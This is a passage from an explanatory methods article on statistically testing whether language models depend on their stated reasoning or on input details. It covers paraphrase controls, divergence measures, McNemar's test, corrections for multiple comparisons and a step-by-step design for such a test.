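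The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the target edit. When researchers increased the share of reworded tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing a heavy edit with a light paraphrase would therefore make the edit look important, while a paraphrase that is too heavy could hide an edit's effect.

### Medical answers and professional biographies

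Yang and colleagues used this method to re-examine MedPerturb, a study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. The data consist of 100 patient descriptions with three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic, or needs resources such as laboratory tests. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language such as exclamations.

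With two Llama 3.1 models and five measures of change, this gave 120 tests. Only five found an effect significantly larger than that of the paraphrase, and all five were for colourful language in the 8-billion-parameter model.

Five of the 120 tests gave significant results, but the tests were not all independent. Each comparison applied five measures to the same model's responses to the same edits, so there were 24 separate comparisons, two of which produced at least one significant result. With only 100 descriptions, the tests could also have missed modest effects.

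Re-running the unedited prompt would not have been a sufficient control. In a separate analysis, 14 of the 24 comparisons showed more change than repeated sampling of the original prompt did, but 12 of those 14 did not show significantly more change than the paraphrase did. The two analyses used different statistics, so the paraphrase may not account for the whole drop from 14 to 2.

A method that rejects so many effects might be unable to detect real ones. To check this, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked the models "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more than after a paraphrase. Making the patient a year older had almost no effect on this answer.

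The method also found a subtler bias. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B classified the people in 4,472 short biographies as professors or nurses. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "professor" to that of "nurse". A drop of 0.5 would take a probability of 50% to about 38%.) This shift rarely changed the answer, because the models usually gave one answer a much higher probability than the other. In Qwen3-32B, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did.

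### Probabilities, changed answers and direction

Counting only changed answers misses most of the effect in the biographies. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the model still answers "yes", so the drop is not counted.

Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the full set of answer probabilities before and after an edit, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M)

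P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, M is their average, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced earlier. The result runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones. The fall from 95% to 85% gives about 0.02, which is small but detectable if it recurs across many prompts.

On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the count of changed answers no longer showed a significant gender effect in Qwen3-8B (p = 0.093), but the divergence still did (p = 0.00002). The divergence has the greatest advantage over the count when nearly all the answers are the same. The smaller Llama model answered "yes" to the question about resources for 99 of the 100 patients, so hardly any answers were close enough to the boundary between "yes" and "no" to change.

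Neither measure records the direction of a change. Suppose a gender swap always makes "professor" less likely, while paraphrases make it more likely as often as less likely. If both edits cause the same amount of change, the excess is zero, even though only the gender swap has a consistent effect. The researchers found the drop of 0.5 with a regression that takes direction into account.

This weakens one of their other null results. On a set of 70 decisions about people, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" in the larger Llama model by 1.00 on average. The researchers found that none of 14 such demographic changes changed the answers significantly more than a paraphrase did. But those tests measured the size of the change, not its direction, so they do not rule out a consistent shift no larger than the variation caused by rewording.

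Some companies do not release their models' probabilities, and the probability of a first token is a poor guide to an open-ended answer. In the test of missing facts, Rastogi found that probabilities and written choices sometimes moved in opposite directions. Researchers who can measure both should report both and state in advance which one their main claim depends on.

### Dependences that a test misses

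A null result is misleading if the model relied on the reason but the test could not detect this reliance. The simplest cause is a question easy enough for the model to answer without any reason. The question-only control is meant to identify such questions.

The reason may also be redundant. Suppose a solution says "4 × 6 = 24" and later "so Maya has 24 pencils". Deleting either sentence leaves the 24 in the text, so neither would appear to matter in a test that removes one sentence at a time. Removing both might make the problem unsolvable. The same can happen with cited passages that repeat a date, or with an internal concept that the model stores in several places.

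A model that can keep writing may also restore the missing content before it answers.

The last cause is a small sample. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of experiments on language technology, points out that a small test set can detect only large differences. Researchers usually want at least 80% power, meaning a test would find a real effect of the expected size at least four times out of five.

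### Dependences that a test wrongly finds

A test can give a positive result because the substitute itself does harm, for example by breaking the format of the answer. The closing sentence that led Qwen 2.5-7B to add minus signs in Garcia's tests did the same to Phi-3-mini, which scored 41% with that sentence and 90% with a plainer one. Neither sentence contains any mathematics, so the 49-point difference does not come from the content of the reasoning. The animal names that Baherwani and colleagues used as filler caused a larger failure of this kind.

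A substitute can also supply a wrong answer. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) separates this harm from the loss of the original content by either deleting one intermediate value or replacing it with a false one in chains of thought given to the small model Gemma-4-E2B. The table shows how often the model still reached the correct answer, in per cent.

| Position of the value | Deleted | Replaced with a false value |
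|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.6 | 18.6 |
| Middle | 77.5 | 22.5 |
| Late | 97.9 | 34.5 |

The model recovered nearly every time the late value was deleted, so the value was almost unnecessary. A researcher who tried only the false value would have seen 34.5% and concluded that the step was essential. The model pointed out the false value in only 34% of cases. The study concludes that models tend to check their input when missing information stops them from proceeding, but do so much less when a false statement lets them continue.

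Finally, a substitute may affect answers because it is strange. The sentence about a football league may have drawn attention to a film's profile because it was odd, and explanations taken from other questions made judge models reject more correct answers. A second substitute that is equally strange but different in content would show how much of the result comes from strangeness.

### A worked example with 200 questions

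Suppose a researcher has a model's reasoning for each of 200 questions. The target edit replaces that reasoning with reasoning from another question, and the control rewords the original, changing a similar amount of text. The researcher records whether each edit changes the model's answer.

| | Control changed the answer | Control did not |
|---|---|---|
| Target edit changed the answer | 20 | 30 |
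| Target edit did not | 12 | 138 |

The target edit changed 50 answers (25%) and the control changed 32 (16%). Twenty answers changed under both edits, so those questions were probably sensitive to any change. Another 138 changed under neither. The other 42 changed under only one edit, and these are the evidence for a difference. If the two edits were equally disruptive, about half of the 42 should have changed under each, but 30 changed under the target edit and 12 under the control.

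McNemar's test measures how unlikely such a split is. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the version with a small correction for working with whole numbers:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of answers that only the target edit changed, and c is the number that only the control changed. In the example:

χ² = (|30 − 12| − 1)² / (30 + 12) = 17² / 42 = 6.9

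A value above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05, and 6.9 corresponds to p = 0.009. The researcher can conclude that foreign reasoning changes more answers than rewording does.

With half as many questions and the same proportions, the split would be 15 to 6, the statistic would fall to 8² / 21 = 3.0, and p would rise to 0.08. The difference between the edits would still be nine percentage points, but it would no longer be statistically significant. If the true proportions were those in the table, a study with 200 questions would find the effect about three times in four. A study with 100 questions would miss it about three times in five, and a researcher who then reported "no effect" would be wrong.

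The number of questions in a study can be a poor guide to the strength of its evidence. In one of Rastogi's follow-up checks, only nine of the 87 questions counted towards the comparison, while Rastogi calculated that it would need roughly 728.

The test also doesn't measure how large the effect is. A split of 30 to 12 gives the same p-value in a study of 200 questions as in one of 20,000, but the difference is nine percentage points in the first and less than a tenth of a point in the second. A report therefore needs to give the size of the difference as well as the p-value.

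Treating the two conditions as separate groups of questions would waste information. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared paired and unpaired calculations on 40 pairs from a language-model leaderboard and found that pairing improved efficiency by a median factor of 2.15. An unpaired analysis would typically need about twice as many questions to detect the same difference.

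### Many tests and several random draws

A threshold of 0.05 allows one false alarm in twenty tests when there is no effect. With twelve independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Yang and colleagues tested their medical results in groups of twelve, so each result needed a p-value below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. Holm's method is less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Once a product exceeds 0.05, that result and all the remaining ones count as not significant.

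Rastogi used Holm's method to correct for making twelve comparisons, which reduced the number of p-values below 0.05 from eight to four. The third smallest p-value, from a split of 25 to 7, was multiplied by ten and rose from 0.0021 to 0.021. The fifth smallest, from a split of 32 to 15, rose from 0.019 to 0.149.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real effects harder to find, so it helps to test few things. It also can't account for tests that a researcher tried and did not report. Khan and Bhuyan wrote down their main outcome and the comparisons they would correct before they ran the scoring program. Baherwani and colleagues had 17 types of filler and many models and prompts, and they instead gave most weight to effects that appeared in several settings.

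Random substitutes add another source of chance, because a piece of foreign reasoning might happen to mention the right answer or be unusually confusing. Using five different pieces for each question reduces this risk. With 200 questions, this gives 1,000 results, but they are not independent, because the five results for a question share that question's difficulty. The researcher should therefore average each question's five results before running a statistical test. Khan and Bhuyan faced a similar problem, because one answer could contain up to seven cited claims. They calculated their margins of error by resampling whole questions instead of single claims.

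For a direction inside a model, the researcher can rank the learned direction among the random ones:

p = (1 + number of random draws with at least as large an effect) / (1 + number of random draws)

Eftekharizadeh used three draws for each control, and with three draws this p-value cannot fall below 0.25. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. Eftekharizadeh instead calculated an interval over questions for each draw and reported the range across draws. The intervals show whether a result holds across questions, but three draws give only a rough idea of what effect other random directions would have.

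### Whether a null result can show that a reason is idle

Eftekharizadeh argues that a null result can never show this, because the information could always have taken a route the test did not cover. Yang and colleagues are similarly careful, and describe their null results as effects they could not distinguish from those of a paraphrase.

An unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the reason, and this caution is especially important for written reasons. A model that relies on a written reason can give the same answer after a random substitute replaces it, because the remaining text repeats the reason's content or the model restores that content itself.

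But if no result could count against a reason, we could not test the claim that the model uses it. A large study can at least limit how big the effect could be. Khan and Bhuyan compared the search agent ReSearch with its base model on NQ and found a difference of 0.1 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 4.2. This is evidence against a large improvement from the agent's training, at least with fixed passages.

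The same reasoning applies to a swapped reason. In an invented study of 1,000 questions, a model is right only with its own reasoning on 16 questions and right only with foreign reasoning on 14. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.9 to 1.3. If the researcher decided beforehand that a difference under two points would not matter, this is good evidence that the content of the reasoning adds nothing important to accuracy on these questions. The 100-question study in the worked example is compatible with anything from almost no difference to about 18 points, so its null result provides very little evidence.

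The disagreement is partly about what "idle" means. A null result from a large enough test can show that a model did not need the content of a reason to reach a given accuracy under given conditions, but not that the model ignored the reason when it was there. Showing that would take null results from several tests with different weaknesses, including some that remove every copy of the content and prevent the model from restoring it. Even then, the conclusion would rest on a judgement about how the reason could plausibly have affected the answer.

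### Designing a test

These steps put the checks in the order in which a researcher would need them.

1. State the claim, including the model, the reason and the outcome. Decide whether the claim is about how a finished model answers or about what it needed in training, and name the smallest effect that would matter.
2. Run the questions with the original reason, with no reason, and with the original reason again. Drop the test, or find harder questions, if the reason does not improve the result. If the outcome is a choice with no correct answer, check that it differs with and without the reason.
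3. List what the substitute should keep and what it should remove. Match its length, position and fluency to the original, or the size of the disturbance if the edit is inside the model.
4. Search the substitutes for correct answers, false answers and instructions. Include at least one that makes no false statement, such as a deletion or neutral text.
5. Add a second substitute with a different weakness. Foreign reasoning may mislead the model and filler may break its format, so a result that holds with both is more convincing than one that holds with either.
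6. Try the whole procedure on a few dozen questions and read the answers. Check by hand that the scoring program records what the model chose.
7. Include an edit that should certainly change the answer and one that should not. If the test fails on these, its other results mean little.
8. Use the trial run to estimate how often only one of the two edits will change the answer, and choose the number of questions from that. Write down the main comparison and the method of correction, then collect new questions for the final test.
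9. Run every condition on the same questions, with several random draws of each substitute. Analyse the results by question, and report the presence and content effects with their intervals, the number of changes in each direction and the spread across draws.
10. After a null result, remove every copy of the content and have the model answer at once, so that it cannot write the content again. After a positive result, compare the substitute with no reason to see how much of the difference is harm. Keep these follow-up tests separate from the main one, since the first result prompted them.
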